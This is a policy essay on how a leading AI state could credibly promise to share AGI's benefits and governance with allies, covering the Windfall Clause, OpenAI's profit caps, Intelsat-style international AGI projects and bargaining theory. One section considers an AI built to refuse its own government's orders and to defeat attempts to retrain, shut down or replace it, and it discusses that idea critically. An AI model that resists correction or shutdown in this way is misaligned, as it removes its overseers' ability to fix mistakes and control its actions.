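A promise will probably hold if keeping it costs no more than the penalty others can impose for breaking it plus the value the promiser places on keeping its word. Suppose the leading state earns $30 trillion a year and promises its allies 1 per cent of that, or $300 billion. The allies could do $500 billion of damage a year by withholding chips and machines, and the leader's voters would give up $100 billion a year to keep their country's word. Those two amounts total $600 billion, so the promise would probably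 hold. In the second and third rows of the table, the leader is ten times richer, its voters would give up ten times as much, and it can do without most of what the allies sell. The amounts are hypothetical.

| Promise | Cost of sharing ($ billion a year) | Penalty | Value of keeping its word | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1% of income, today | 300 | 500 | 100 | Kept |
| 1% of income, when ten times richer | 3,000 | 200 | 1,000 | Broken |
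| A fixed $300 billion, when ten times richer | 300 | 200 | 1,000 | Kept |

The leader breaks the second promise even though its voters are as honest as before. It keeps the third, but that promise gives its allies only 0.1 per cent of its income. A promise not to dominate its allies could be the hardest to keep, because the leader gains more from breaking it as its power grows.

*Demonstrating Restraint* calls this the "power shift problem". It also describes a "type shift problem", in which new leaders may take over or power may change the current ones, so even a sincere government can't vouch for its successors. The paper is about reassuring rivals such as China, which might start a war to stop American AI. Allies are very unlikely to do that, so Washington has less reason to bind itself to reassure them.

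### The Windfall Clause

Companies could also promise to share. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies pledge, before any of them had a serious prospect of extraordinarily large profits, to give part of such profits to humanity. The pledge would work like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy. In the paper's example, a company makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars.

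| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket ($ billion) | Payment ($ billion) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 268 | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 2,412 | 24 |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 2,320 | 464 |
| Over 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, or just under 10 per cent of its profit. At today's world output of about $120 trillion, a company that made $300 billion would owe only $1.8 billion.

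The pledge has a low expected cost if a company signs it early. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million for a company with a 1 per cent chance of ever owing $488 billion a year. Discounting at their rate of 10 per cent seems to give a figure closer to $1 billion, which is still modest for a large company. They argue that American courts would judge the pledge by its expected cost at signing, as they would for share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when it was a small company, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them.

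But once the profits arrived, the company would owe $488 billion a year, and its directors might shift profits to a subsidiary that had not signed the clause. Auditors could check the reported profit, but would find it harder to show that it should have been higher. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about such evasion and accept that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately ignores it.

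### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI made a similar promise. In 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and any excess would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company (Fortune, 2019). If someone invested $10 million and the stake grew to $5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $4 billion. OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff.

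A rule change reportedly let the caps rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would have multiplied them by six in a decade. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced them with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares.

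This change helps the nonprofit if OpenAI is moderately successful, but hurts it in the extreme case the caps were meant for. Suppose the caps had limited everyone else to $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the caps, but would now have $260 billion. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion under the caps, but would now have $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds.

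Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, defends OpenAI's restructuring on the grounds that the Foundation now has a way to get major resources before AGI arrives. He chairs OpenAI's board, but his argument has merit because shares are more dependable than a claim on profits that may never exist.

OpenAI gave up its caps on investors' returns because it needed money. It wrote that its founders had not foreseen needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Half of a planned $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. The main outsiders who could penalise OpenAI were the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

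The attorneys general won 20 concessions, including the Foundation's power to halt the release of a model, but they did not preserve the profit caps. Critics of the change at Not For Private Gain call the result a substantial improvement on the original plan in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The company also had to adopt OpenAI's charter, which promises broadly distributed benefits. Under the charter, if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI should stop competing with it and help it. But Not For Private Gain notes that this pledge is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would be legally binding.

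The Foundation has promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against harm from AI, but has set no timetable. No foreign country has a right to any of the money. If India thought it deserved a share, it would have to persuade either the Foundation's directors or two officials who answer to American voters. Nearly all of the directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the change.

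### If the company's government objects

Even a company that wanted to pay foreigners might not be able to. Under a 1977 US law, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block payments abroad, though the law generally exempts donations of food and medicine. Congress could also tax the payments, as it has taxed some cash transfers abroad since January 2026. Anthropic shut down two models within hours of a government letter in June 2026, and it would probably have obeyed an order to stop payments too.

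O'Keefe and colleagues suggest releasing companies from the Windfall Clause if their payments and taxes together became too heavy. This would make companies more willing to sign, but it would also let Congress take the share meant for foreigners just by raising taxes.

An international fund might offer some protection against a broken promise. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes one that would collect contributions from AI companies and leading states. A group of governments could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends around the world. The US government would find it hard to recover money that a fund in Geneva had already received and invested outside the United States, but it could still stop the next payment.

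### What states have promised and delivered

Besides money, a leading state can share access to AI or the resources for building it, such as chips and technical training. Dennis and colleagues point out that money is the most flexible, since the recipient can spend it on anything, but that distributing it could be legally and practically harder than sharing access. The forms of sharing also differ in how easily the leader can take them back. It can end access to a model in minutes and stop payments at the next budget, but it can't easily recover chips it has delivered or knowledge it has taught, and it can't recall a published model at all. Recipients can therefore depend most on the forms that are hardest to take back, but a state guarding its lead would be least willing to share those.

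Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise could leave a country worse off than no promise, because the country might have neglected its own technology while it waited. They also think the leader could coerce other countries by restricting a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then easing the restriction in exchange for concessions. Foreign aid is not an encouraging precedent, since only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations' long-standing target for rich countries of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

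COVAX, the international programme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, is a better test because it involved a new technology that everyone wanted at once. It was set up in 2020 to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021, but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. The People's Vaccine Alliance, a coalition of campaign groups, found in October 2021 that rich countries had delivered 261 million of the 1.8 billion doses they had promised to donate, or 14 per cent. Britain had delivered just under 10 million of its 100 million. Canada had delivered about 3 million of its 40 million, and earlier that year had claimed COVAX doses for its own citizens. Both are middle powers that might want others to share AI with them, and both had delivered a smaller share of their pledges than the United States, which had delivered 16 per cent.

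COVAX also shows how a government can stop a company from keeping its contracts. It relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government halted most vaccine exports until the autumn. UNICEF, which handled deliveries, estimated that COVAX would be 190 million doses short by the end of June.

By the end of 2023, COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses and saved many lives. But most arrived after rich countries had vaccinated their own people and had much less to lose by sharing. A year's delay could also greatly reduce the value of a promise to share AI if the leader were using a much better model by then.

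### Penalties for breaking a promise

*Demonstrating Restraint* argues that a leader could not prove its good faith by paying something in advance. Suppose the United States gave its allies $100 billion. A government that intended to keep its promises might pay that, but so would one that expected to gain $1 trillion by breaking them later. The allies could easily verify the payment, but they would learn little from it about which kind of government they were dealing with. Regular instalments have the same weakness if the leader pays them regardless of what else it does.

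For a penalty to make a promise believable, it must apply only if the promise is broken. Political scientists call accepting such a penalty "tying hands", and the simplest way to do it is to promise in public. Everyone can verify what the leading state said, but not how much it would suffer for breaking its word. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if they gained from it. Other countries might want to punish the leading state, but they would have less to withhold from it if it were far ahead. The paper concludes that damage to the leading state's reputation would probably not be enough. It also suggests a law requiring the president to consult Congress before using force, but such a law would not stop the president from cutting off an ally's access to AI.

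An automatic penalty would not depend on anyone's willingness to punish the leader. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If a participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

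For AI, the paper describes a hypothetical switch that would cut power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Inspectors would have to verify the switch, the sensors, and the absence of other data centres that could do the same work. An enemy might fake the signal to disable American defences, or the United States might secretly build systems without the switch.

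### Assets within reach of allies

Foreign shareholdings would require fewer new institutions. Tom Davidson of Forethought suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Norway's sovereign wealth fund already owns more than 1 per cent of Nvidia. If an AI company paid out $5 trillion a year, a 1 per cent stake would bring in $50 billion. Share registers and audited accounts make ownership easy to verify, and a company can't cheat its foreign shareholders of dividends without also cheating Americans who own the same class of shares.

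The American government could still treat foreign shareholders differently from American ones. It could freeze their shares, as Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022. It could also raise their taxes, as Congress considered doing in 2025 to investors from countries whose own taxes it thought unfair. Congress dropped the idea after other G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from parts of a global minimum tax. A middle power would also have to pay the market price for its shares, and could lose heavily if AI disappointed investors. The company could promise access to its AI in return for the investment, but the American government could still forbid the company to provide it.

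The leader could also put assets in escrow, which means giving them to a third party that returns them only if the owner keeps its promise. Money is a poor choice, because a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial after years of rapid growth, and the leader could wait until it got the money back and then break its promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests using AI chips, or perhaps historical artefacts, since AI can't make more of them. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them.

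Inspectors could count the chips, but the host country would have to decide whether the United States had broken its promise, and act before the United States, a much stronger country, took the chips back. The United States could also make losing the chips bearable by building more data centres at home.

Davidson proposes a harsher version, which he credits to the AI Futures Project. Allies would supply chips in return for access to frontier AI, and would also get kill switches to destroy data centres inside the United States if Washington cut off that access. Putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in orbit, would have a similar effect. Allied engineers would have to test the switches regularly and check that every data centre had one.

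An ally might not dare to use its switch against the country that protects it. A hacker or a frightened official might use one by mistake. If ten allies each had a switch with a 1 per cent chance of wrongful use in a year, the chance of at least one wrongful use would be almost 10 per cent. Requiring several allies to agree would make accidents less likely, but Washington could then avoid the penalty by buying off a few of them.

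### AI that refuses to subjugate other countries

The leader could instead build its AI so that it would not help to dominate anyone. Developers already train their models to follow model specifications, which are documents that describe how the AI should behave. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers adding respect for other countries' sovereignty to these specifications. Allies could read the specification and test the models they had access to. They would find it much harder to verify how a secret military model would behave or that nobody had retrained it, since anyone with a model's parameters can retrain it cheaply. Even a model that refused to plan an invasion might help to invent a better drone, which the army could then use without the model.

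Davidson wants superintelligence to refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty, even if its government orders it to. He presents this as a fallback in case middle powers can't keep enough economic and military strength. The leading state could still outgrow the middle powers economically, but their citizens could be rich and free of its interference. In the optimistic case, the leading state gives up very little, because conquest was never an important goal, and it benefits because other countries trade with it and don't attack its data centres.

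Someone would have to define interference. An AI that refused to help bomb Toronto might still help write a trade agreement that Canada would have little choice but to accept. Davidson suggests going further and training the AI to guarantee other countries equal access to frontier AI, which would address more of the allies' fears.

Davidson's own, more serious objection is that a government that changed its mind could retrain the AI, turn it off, build a new one without the restriction, or bomb its data centres. The restriction would be truly binding only if the AI could defeat all these attempts, so the leading state would have to give a machine lasting military and political power, which Davidson expects many people to find insane. To verify the arrangement, allies would need to know not only how developers had trained the AI but also whether it would win a struggle against its own government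 and any other AI that government controlled. Davidson compares this to predicting the winner of a civil war.

An AI that nobody could change would protect middle powers from the American government, but it would be dangerous if its developers had made a mistake. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that people may need to correct an AI's goals to prevent accidents, and that a technique for preventing changes could also make bad principles permanent.

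Davidson thinks the realistic path is to hand over control to AI gradually, with no clear point at which people could no longer take it back. In the meantime, he wants middle powers to demand to see the specifications of powerful models used by the American government, and to argue that military AI should obey international law. Officials could agree that they would change those specifications only through a public procedure. If they kept to it, people would stay in charge of the AI and allies would get some warning of a change.

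## Proposals for allies to help govern a US-led AGI project

Several writers would give allied governments a part in the project that builds AGI, because being able to read the rules for an American model doesn't let an ally change them. Some would share the project's products with allies, and others would give allies a vote on what it builds. Most assume that the United States would lead.

### What the designs offer

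Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described two circles of partners in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. The inner circle would develop superintelligence together and would include Britain because of Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea because of their chip industries, and other democratic allies. The outer circle, which could include non-democracies, would give up its own projects in return for access to the peaceful uses of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them.

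Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed an "entente" in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* the same year. A coalition of democracies would use its control over chips to get ahead in AI, achieve military superiority, and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Rivals would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei doesn't explain how the members would make decisions.

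*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), modelled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and use their control of chips to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. Because the allies would only coordinate regulation, they would have no role in governing an American project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines a similar rule on chips with a joint project, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could carry out the largest training runs.

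Sharing only the peaceful uses could be difficult. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. General-purpose AI would be even harder to divide into peaceful and military parts.

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits equitably. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this.

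The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. It admits that the plan is "almost certainly off-base in the specifics". The founders would be the Five Eyes countries, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban comparable training runs outside the project. France and India could only buy in later.

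| Design | Members | Who decides | Model parameters and computers | Benefits | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | US and close allies, plus an outer circle | No voting rule | In the US or close allies, under tight security | Joint development; peaceful uses for the outer circle | Not covered |
| Amodei | Democracies, then their supporters | No voting rule | Not covered | Protection and AI products | Not covered |
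| Chips for Peace | US and allies | Each state regulates its own developers | Stay with companies | Shared with countries that would miss out | Could cost a country its chips |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Members together | Held by the consortium | Equitable shares | A leaver could not build its own AGI |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Votes follow investment; US has 52% | Parameters split among founders; half the computers in the US | Profits and frontier chips | No procedure |

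Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allied founders would have 15 per cent of the shares between them. If they covered the same percentage of the cost and split it equally, each would pay about $19 billion, roughly a quarter of Britain's annual defence budget. If the project later earned $5 trillion a year, each would receive about $94 billion a year.

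Another 10 per cent of the shares would go to all countries in good standing, meaning mainly those that had not trained frontier models without permission or attacked a member. Half of these shares would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. India would get about 0.9 per cent of the total, or $46 billion a year, without paying anything. But a country would need more than 1 per cent of the investment for a seat on the board.

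### Counting the votes

With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could make most decisions alone, because most decisions need only a simple majority. If the threshold were 60 per cent, it would need another 8 per cent from other voters. Forethought wants a two-thirds majority for major decisions, such as which company does the work, what goals the AI has, and when to deploy it. The table assumes that the allied founders have equal shares and that every share carries a vote.

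| Votes required | Extra votes the US needs | Allied founders needed to supply them | Votes needed to block the US |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| More than 50% | 0 | 0 | Impossible |
| 60% | 8 | 5 | More than 40 of the other 48 |
| Two-thirds | 14.7 | 8 | More than 33.3 of the other 48 |

The other members have only 48 per cent of the votes, so they could not pass anything the United States opposed. They could block American proposals, but only by voting together. Under the 60 per cent rule, the United States could win with a sixth of their votes, which might come from small investors who wanted something else from Washington.

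The allied founders' 15 per cent share is too small to block anything. Forethought therefore proposes that major decisions also require the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Any four founders could then block a major decision, whatever their shares.

However, the draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out this second condition. It also lets companies buy shares that carry no votes. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the votes, and could reach a two-thirds majority alone. An ally should insist on the condition about founders or a cap on the American share of votes.

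Forethought proposes giving allies influence over only a few decisions, because it thinks this would make the project easier for the US government to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

### How Intelsat's votes changed

Intelsat began with a similar imbalance in 1964. According to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the United States had a quota of 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American figure as 60.1, which is probably an error. The difference matters because new members could dilute the original quotas by up to 17 per cent. The United States would have kept a majority, with 50.6 per cent, if it started at 61, but would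 have fallen to 49.9 if it started at 60.1.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and the type of satellite, needed votes totalling at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's. Washington had insisted on inviting Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans, who negotiated as a bloc. Those three had only 8.5 points between them, so Washington also needed some European votes. If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

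The allies gained power under Intelsat's permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973. The text published by the United Nations caps any board member at 40 per cent of the votes. A substantive decision needed either four members with two-thirds of the votes, or all the members except three, whatever their shares. The United States could therefore be outvoted if fewer than three other members sided with it. The American company Comsat had to give up managing the system after six years. By 1996 Comsat's share of Intelsat had fallen to 19 per cent, according to GAO, the US government's audit office.

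American influence shrank because shares depended on how much each country used the satellites, and other countries came to use them more. Both sides had expected this. Washington wanted a quick agreement while it was far ahead, and the Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later.

Forethought's proposal follows Intelsat in starting with interim terms, with permanent ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045. But if the American lead in AI grew in the meantime, allies would have less to bargain with in the second negotiation. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to give up later influence in exchange for early control. Intelsat members could leave on three months' notice after settling their debts, whereas a country that left the AGI project to train its own frontier model would lose all AI-related trade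 with the members.

### Who holds the machines

Intelsat's members had votes, but they depended on American rockets to launch satellites. The 1964 agreement gave members free use of inventions made under Intelsat contracts, except those related to launching satellites. When France and West Germany built a communications satellite, Symphonie, they had to ask the United States to launch it. The United States agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially. Europe solved the problem by building its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

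Suppose an AGI project has 10 million AI chips, half of them in the United States and the rest divided equally among eight allies. The board votes against deploying a dangerous model, but the American government takes over the data centres on its territory and deploys it anyway. It now has 5 million chips and most of the engineers who know how to run the model, while each ally has 625,000 chips. The allies have no way to enforce the board's decision, even though the vote was valid.

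Forethought anticipates such a takeover and proposes two safeguards. One is the kill switch, which has the same problems here as in enforcing promises to share. The other is to encrypt the model's parameters and give each founder part of the key. The key could be split into nine parts so that any six founders could unlock the model, while five would learn nothing about it.

Such cryptography already exists, but chips normally have to decrypt a model before they can run it. Once six founders had agreed to use the model, American engineers could try to copy the decrypted version from the machines in their own data centres. Preventing this would require very tamper-resistant hardware, and Forethought proposes the split only "if technically feasible". Even if the model stayed secure, the United States could use its other computers to train a replacement.

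### Britain and the atomic bomb

Aschenbrenner models his proposed inner circle of allies on a wartime agreement that gave Britain a veto over the American atomic bomb. In 1941, when British scientists were ahead in working out how to build such a bomb, President Roosevelt suggested a joint effort. Britain responded coolly. By the summer of 1942 it wanted to join, but the Americans were overtaking it, and in early 1943 they sharply reduced the information they shared.

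Roosevelt and Winston Churchill restored cooperation with the Quebec Agreement of 19 August 1943. The two countries promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it without each other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. Churchill let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would get after the war.

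British scientists then joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, and in July 1945 Britain formally consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. By then the bombs, the factories and the aircraft were all American. A British refusal would have broken up the partnership but probably would not have stopped the bombing.

Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in September 1944 to continue full nuclear cooperation after the war. But they kept their agreements secret, and after Roosevelt died, officials could not find the American copy of the 1944 agreement. Congress did not know about the agreements when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act), which barred the government from sharing information about nuclear weapons with any other country.

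In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent. It also let the United States have its share of uranium from the Belgian Congo for two years. In return it got some technical information, but none about making weapons.

British ministers had decided a year earlier to build their own bomb, and Britain tested it in October 1952. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which made the US government much more interested in pooling scientific work with its allies. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb the following month. In July 1958 Congress changed the law to allow close cooperation with allies that had made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons. Only Britain qualified, and it signed an agreement with the United States the next day.

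A public treaty approved by the Senate would be harder to overlook than the Quebec Agreement, but Congress could still override it in American law with a later act. Britain regained access partly because it had shown that it could build the weapons alone. A country that had stopped training frontier models, as Forethought's plan requires, would find it very hard to show that it could build them alone.

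### The Manhattan Trap

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the usual reasons for racing to build AGI are also reasons not to. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are right, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded.

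The United States could avoid that danger if China did not understand the stakes, but this contradicts the second assumption. The project would probably be too large to hide. China might hold back if it thought it could still win, but then an American victory would be far from certain. Adding allies would not make the project less threatening to China, and it would put some of the likely targets on allied territory.

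The paper similarly argues that a lead would probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is also when its developers would be most likely to lose control of it. If they kept control, they would have enough power to dominate their own country as well as others. According to the paper, American democracy probably would not survive this.

The paper concludes that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears the other will. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, racing together at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. A country should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Inspections could raise that likelihood, though the paper seems too optimistic that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian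 AI.

The conclusion changes if a government values winning alone more than mutual restraint, because racing is then the better choice whatever the other side does. Amodei, who hopes for an "eternal 1991", seems to value a democratic victory that highly.

Aschenbrenner replies that China will race anyway, and that a comfortable lead would give the democracies time to work on safety. Forethought makes the same point about time and adds that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because members afraid of one another will demand checks and balances. It accepts that a coalition might be slow, make poor decisions and leak secrets.

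Forethought would try to avoid provoking China by inviting it to join after the founders, and would leave Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. If China stayed out, it could still buy access to some models and receive a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. But it would have to stop training frontier models in exchange for promises from an organisation in which it had no veto. China would probably refuse if it were only about six months behind.

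### Whether Washington would agree

American policy has treated allies as customers and suppliers. A Biden administration rule would have let a small group of close allies buy AI chips and store advanced models with almost no restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The rule gave them no say in what American companies built, and the Trump administration withdrew it just before it was due to take effect.

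On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on superintelligence. The terms reported by the Associated Press cover internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and give allied governments no role. Trump then appointed an American official, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The November supply-chain declaration includes allies, but only in working groups.

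Forethought acknowledges that its plan is far from current politics. It wants a design ready in case opinion changes suddenly, which it thinks could happen if governments came to believe that AGI was close. The United States would then have reasons to join, including shared costs, foreign talent and a first claim on scarce chips. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment or close their markets. Forethought thinks these threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little under the plan. But allies would get only a limited role in return, so they have reason to ask whether it is worth using up their leverage.

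The history of Intelsat is somewhat encouraging for allies. The United States could have built the satellite system alone, but it chose a multilateral one before its allies had applied any real pressure. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to allow ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. Selling AI over the internet requires less foreign cooperation than Intelsat did, though making the chips requires much more.

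Forethought recommends that allies form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, much as the Europeans did for Intelsat. The Europeans also considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, but dropped the idea because they lacked the technology. The Netherlands and South Korea could make a more believable threat today, as long as the United States cannot replace Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips.

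## The argument for securing agreements before the lead becomes decisive

If the United States finds substitutes for Dutch chipmaking machines and South Korean memory chips, the Netherlands and South Korea will have less to bargain with than they have today. Several writers therefore want middle powers to secure agreements soon. Their argument has four premises:

1. Middle powers have leverage over the leading state now.
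2. That leverage will shrink as the lead grows.
3. An agreement made now can last after the leverage has gone.
4. The leader will offer worse terms later.

Countries that control a chokepoint clearly have some leverage now. That leverage will probably shrink in the long run, even if it rises for a few years first. The hardest claim to defend is that an agreement can outlast the leverage that produced it.

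### Bargaining while power shifts

James Fearon, who thinks nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, explained in a 1995 article why states go to war. War is destructive, so both sides would usually do better to agree in advance on terms that reflect the likely result. One reason they may fail is the commitment problem. A state growing weaker expects its rival to break today's terms later, and may fight while it still has a chance.

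Robert Powell, another political scientist, argued in 2006 that such bargains fail when a large amount of power shifts quickly. The rising state can keep the peace if it can give the weaker state enough now to make up for what the weaker state will lose later. If that loss is too large, the rising state cannot offer enough.

Suppose the leading state and a group of middle powers can produce 100 units of value a year by working together. Without an agreement, the leader would have 40 and the middle powers 20, so an agreement adds 40. If they split that surplus equally, the leader gets 60 and the middle powers get 40. In general, if the leader would have l without an agreement and the middle powers would have m, an equal split of the surplus gives the middle powers (100 + m − l) / 2.

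| Situation | Leader's outside option | Middle powers' outside option | Leader gets | Middle powers get |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 |
| Leader needs chips more urgently | 30 | 20 | 55 | 45 |
| Lead is decisive | 90 | 2 | 94 | 6 |
| Lead is decisive and output is ten times larger | 900 | 20 | 940 | 60 |

The last row shows that later terms may not be worse in every respect. The middle powers' share falls from 40 to 6 per cent, but they receive 60 instead of 40 because there is much more to divide, so their citizens could be better off than today. A small share is more worrying for a country's independence, because military strength depends on how much a country has compared with others.

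### What the early 40 is worth

A promise of 40 to the middle powers today could lose most of its value once the leader's outside option reached 90. The leader would get 60 under the agreement, but 94 if it broke the agreement and bargained again. It would therefore keep the promise only if the penalty for breaking it were larger than 34. Without such a penalty, the middle powers would get 6, the same as if they had never signed.

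If the penalty were 10, the leader would keep any promise of up to 16 and break a promise of 40. Middle powers could therefore get more by asking for 16 than by asking for 40. They could also ask for a heavier penalty, such as the loss of assets that the leader keeps on their territory.

Another solution is for the middle powers to take payment early. Suppose an embargo on chips would cut their income this year from 40 to 30 but stop the leader from pulling ahead. If only this year and next mattered, the embargo would give them 70 (30 this year and 40 next year), while doing nothing would give them 46 (40 this year and 6 next year). The leader could persuade them not to impose the embargo by paying them enough to raise this year's income to 64, which would also bring their two-year total to 70.

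If the next ten years mattered as well as this one, the embargo would be worth 430 to middle powers and doing nothing would be worth 100. The leader would have to give them 370 this year, when there is only 100 to divide. This is the kind of failure Powell described. On these numbers, middle powers should disrupt the leader's AI programme and refuse any deal. But they could not be sure that an embargo would stop the programme, and the leader might retaliate by inflicting a loss much greater than 10.

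Some agreements outlast the power of those who made them. In 1945 Britain and France secured permanent seats and vetoes on the UN Security Council. They still have both because nobody can amend the UN Charter without their consent, even though they have lost their empires and India's economy has overtaken theirs or come close. But the agreement has protected France's seat much better than its influence over American decisions. In 2003 the French threat of a veto did not stop the United States from invading Iraq.

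### Before anyone knows who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if governments work on them before AI starts to transform research. As long as nobody knows who will win, a promise that the winner will share is a kind of insurance.

Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning 100, the loser gets nothing, and each values an amount in proportion to its square root. Each would accept a guaranteed 25 instead of the gamble, leaving 50 to divide between them or give to others. If the United States became 90 per cent likely to win, it would accept no less than 81 and China would accept 1, so only 18 would be left. At 99 per cent, about 2 would be left.

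The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is an encouraging but limited precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union did not yet know which of them would reach the Moon first when they agreed that no country could claim it. The United States kept the agreement after landing in 1969, but it had little to gain from owning the Moon. A middle power is also in a weaker position than either superpower was then. Neither the United States nor China needs protection against Canada winning the AI race, so Canada would benefit from an early agreement only if the superpowers wanted its signature or its help with enforcement.

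If governments wait, diplomacy might also be too slow to produce an agreement in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a century of technological change in ten years. At that pace, they calculate, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments took nine years to negotiate the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and a negotiation that long would span 90 years' worth of technological change.

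### The Vassal's Wager and a treaty without the superpowers

Amadori and colleagues use the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins and then respects its ally's sovereignty. The patron would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. Even then, the ally would have no recourse against the patron. If the chances of these three steps were 60, 80 and 80 per cent, and the patron had a 70 per cent chance of then respecting the ally's sovereignty, the wager would succeed about 27 per cent of the time.

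A country that refused the wager and stayed neutral could still suffer from a war or a loss of control over AI. Amadori and colleagues conclude that middle powers should try to stop everyone from building superintelligence. In a second paper, they propose a treaty for this that neither superpower would have to join at first.

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, countries could show that they were willing to take part without provoking the superpowers or sacrificing much. The European Union and India together would just about meet both conditions. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would easily meet the GDP condition, but they have only about 9 per cent of the world's people.

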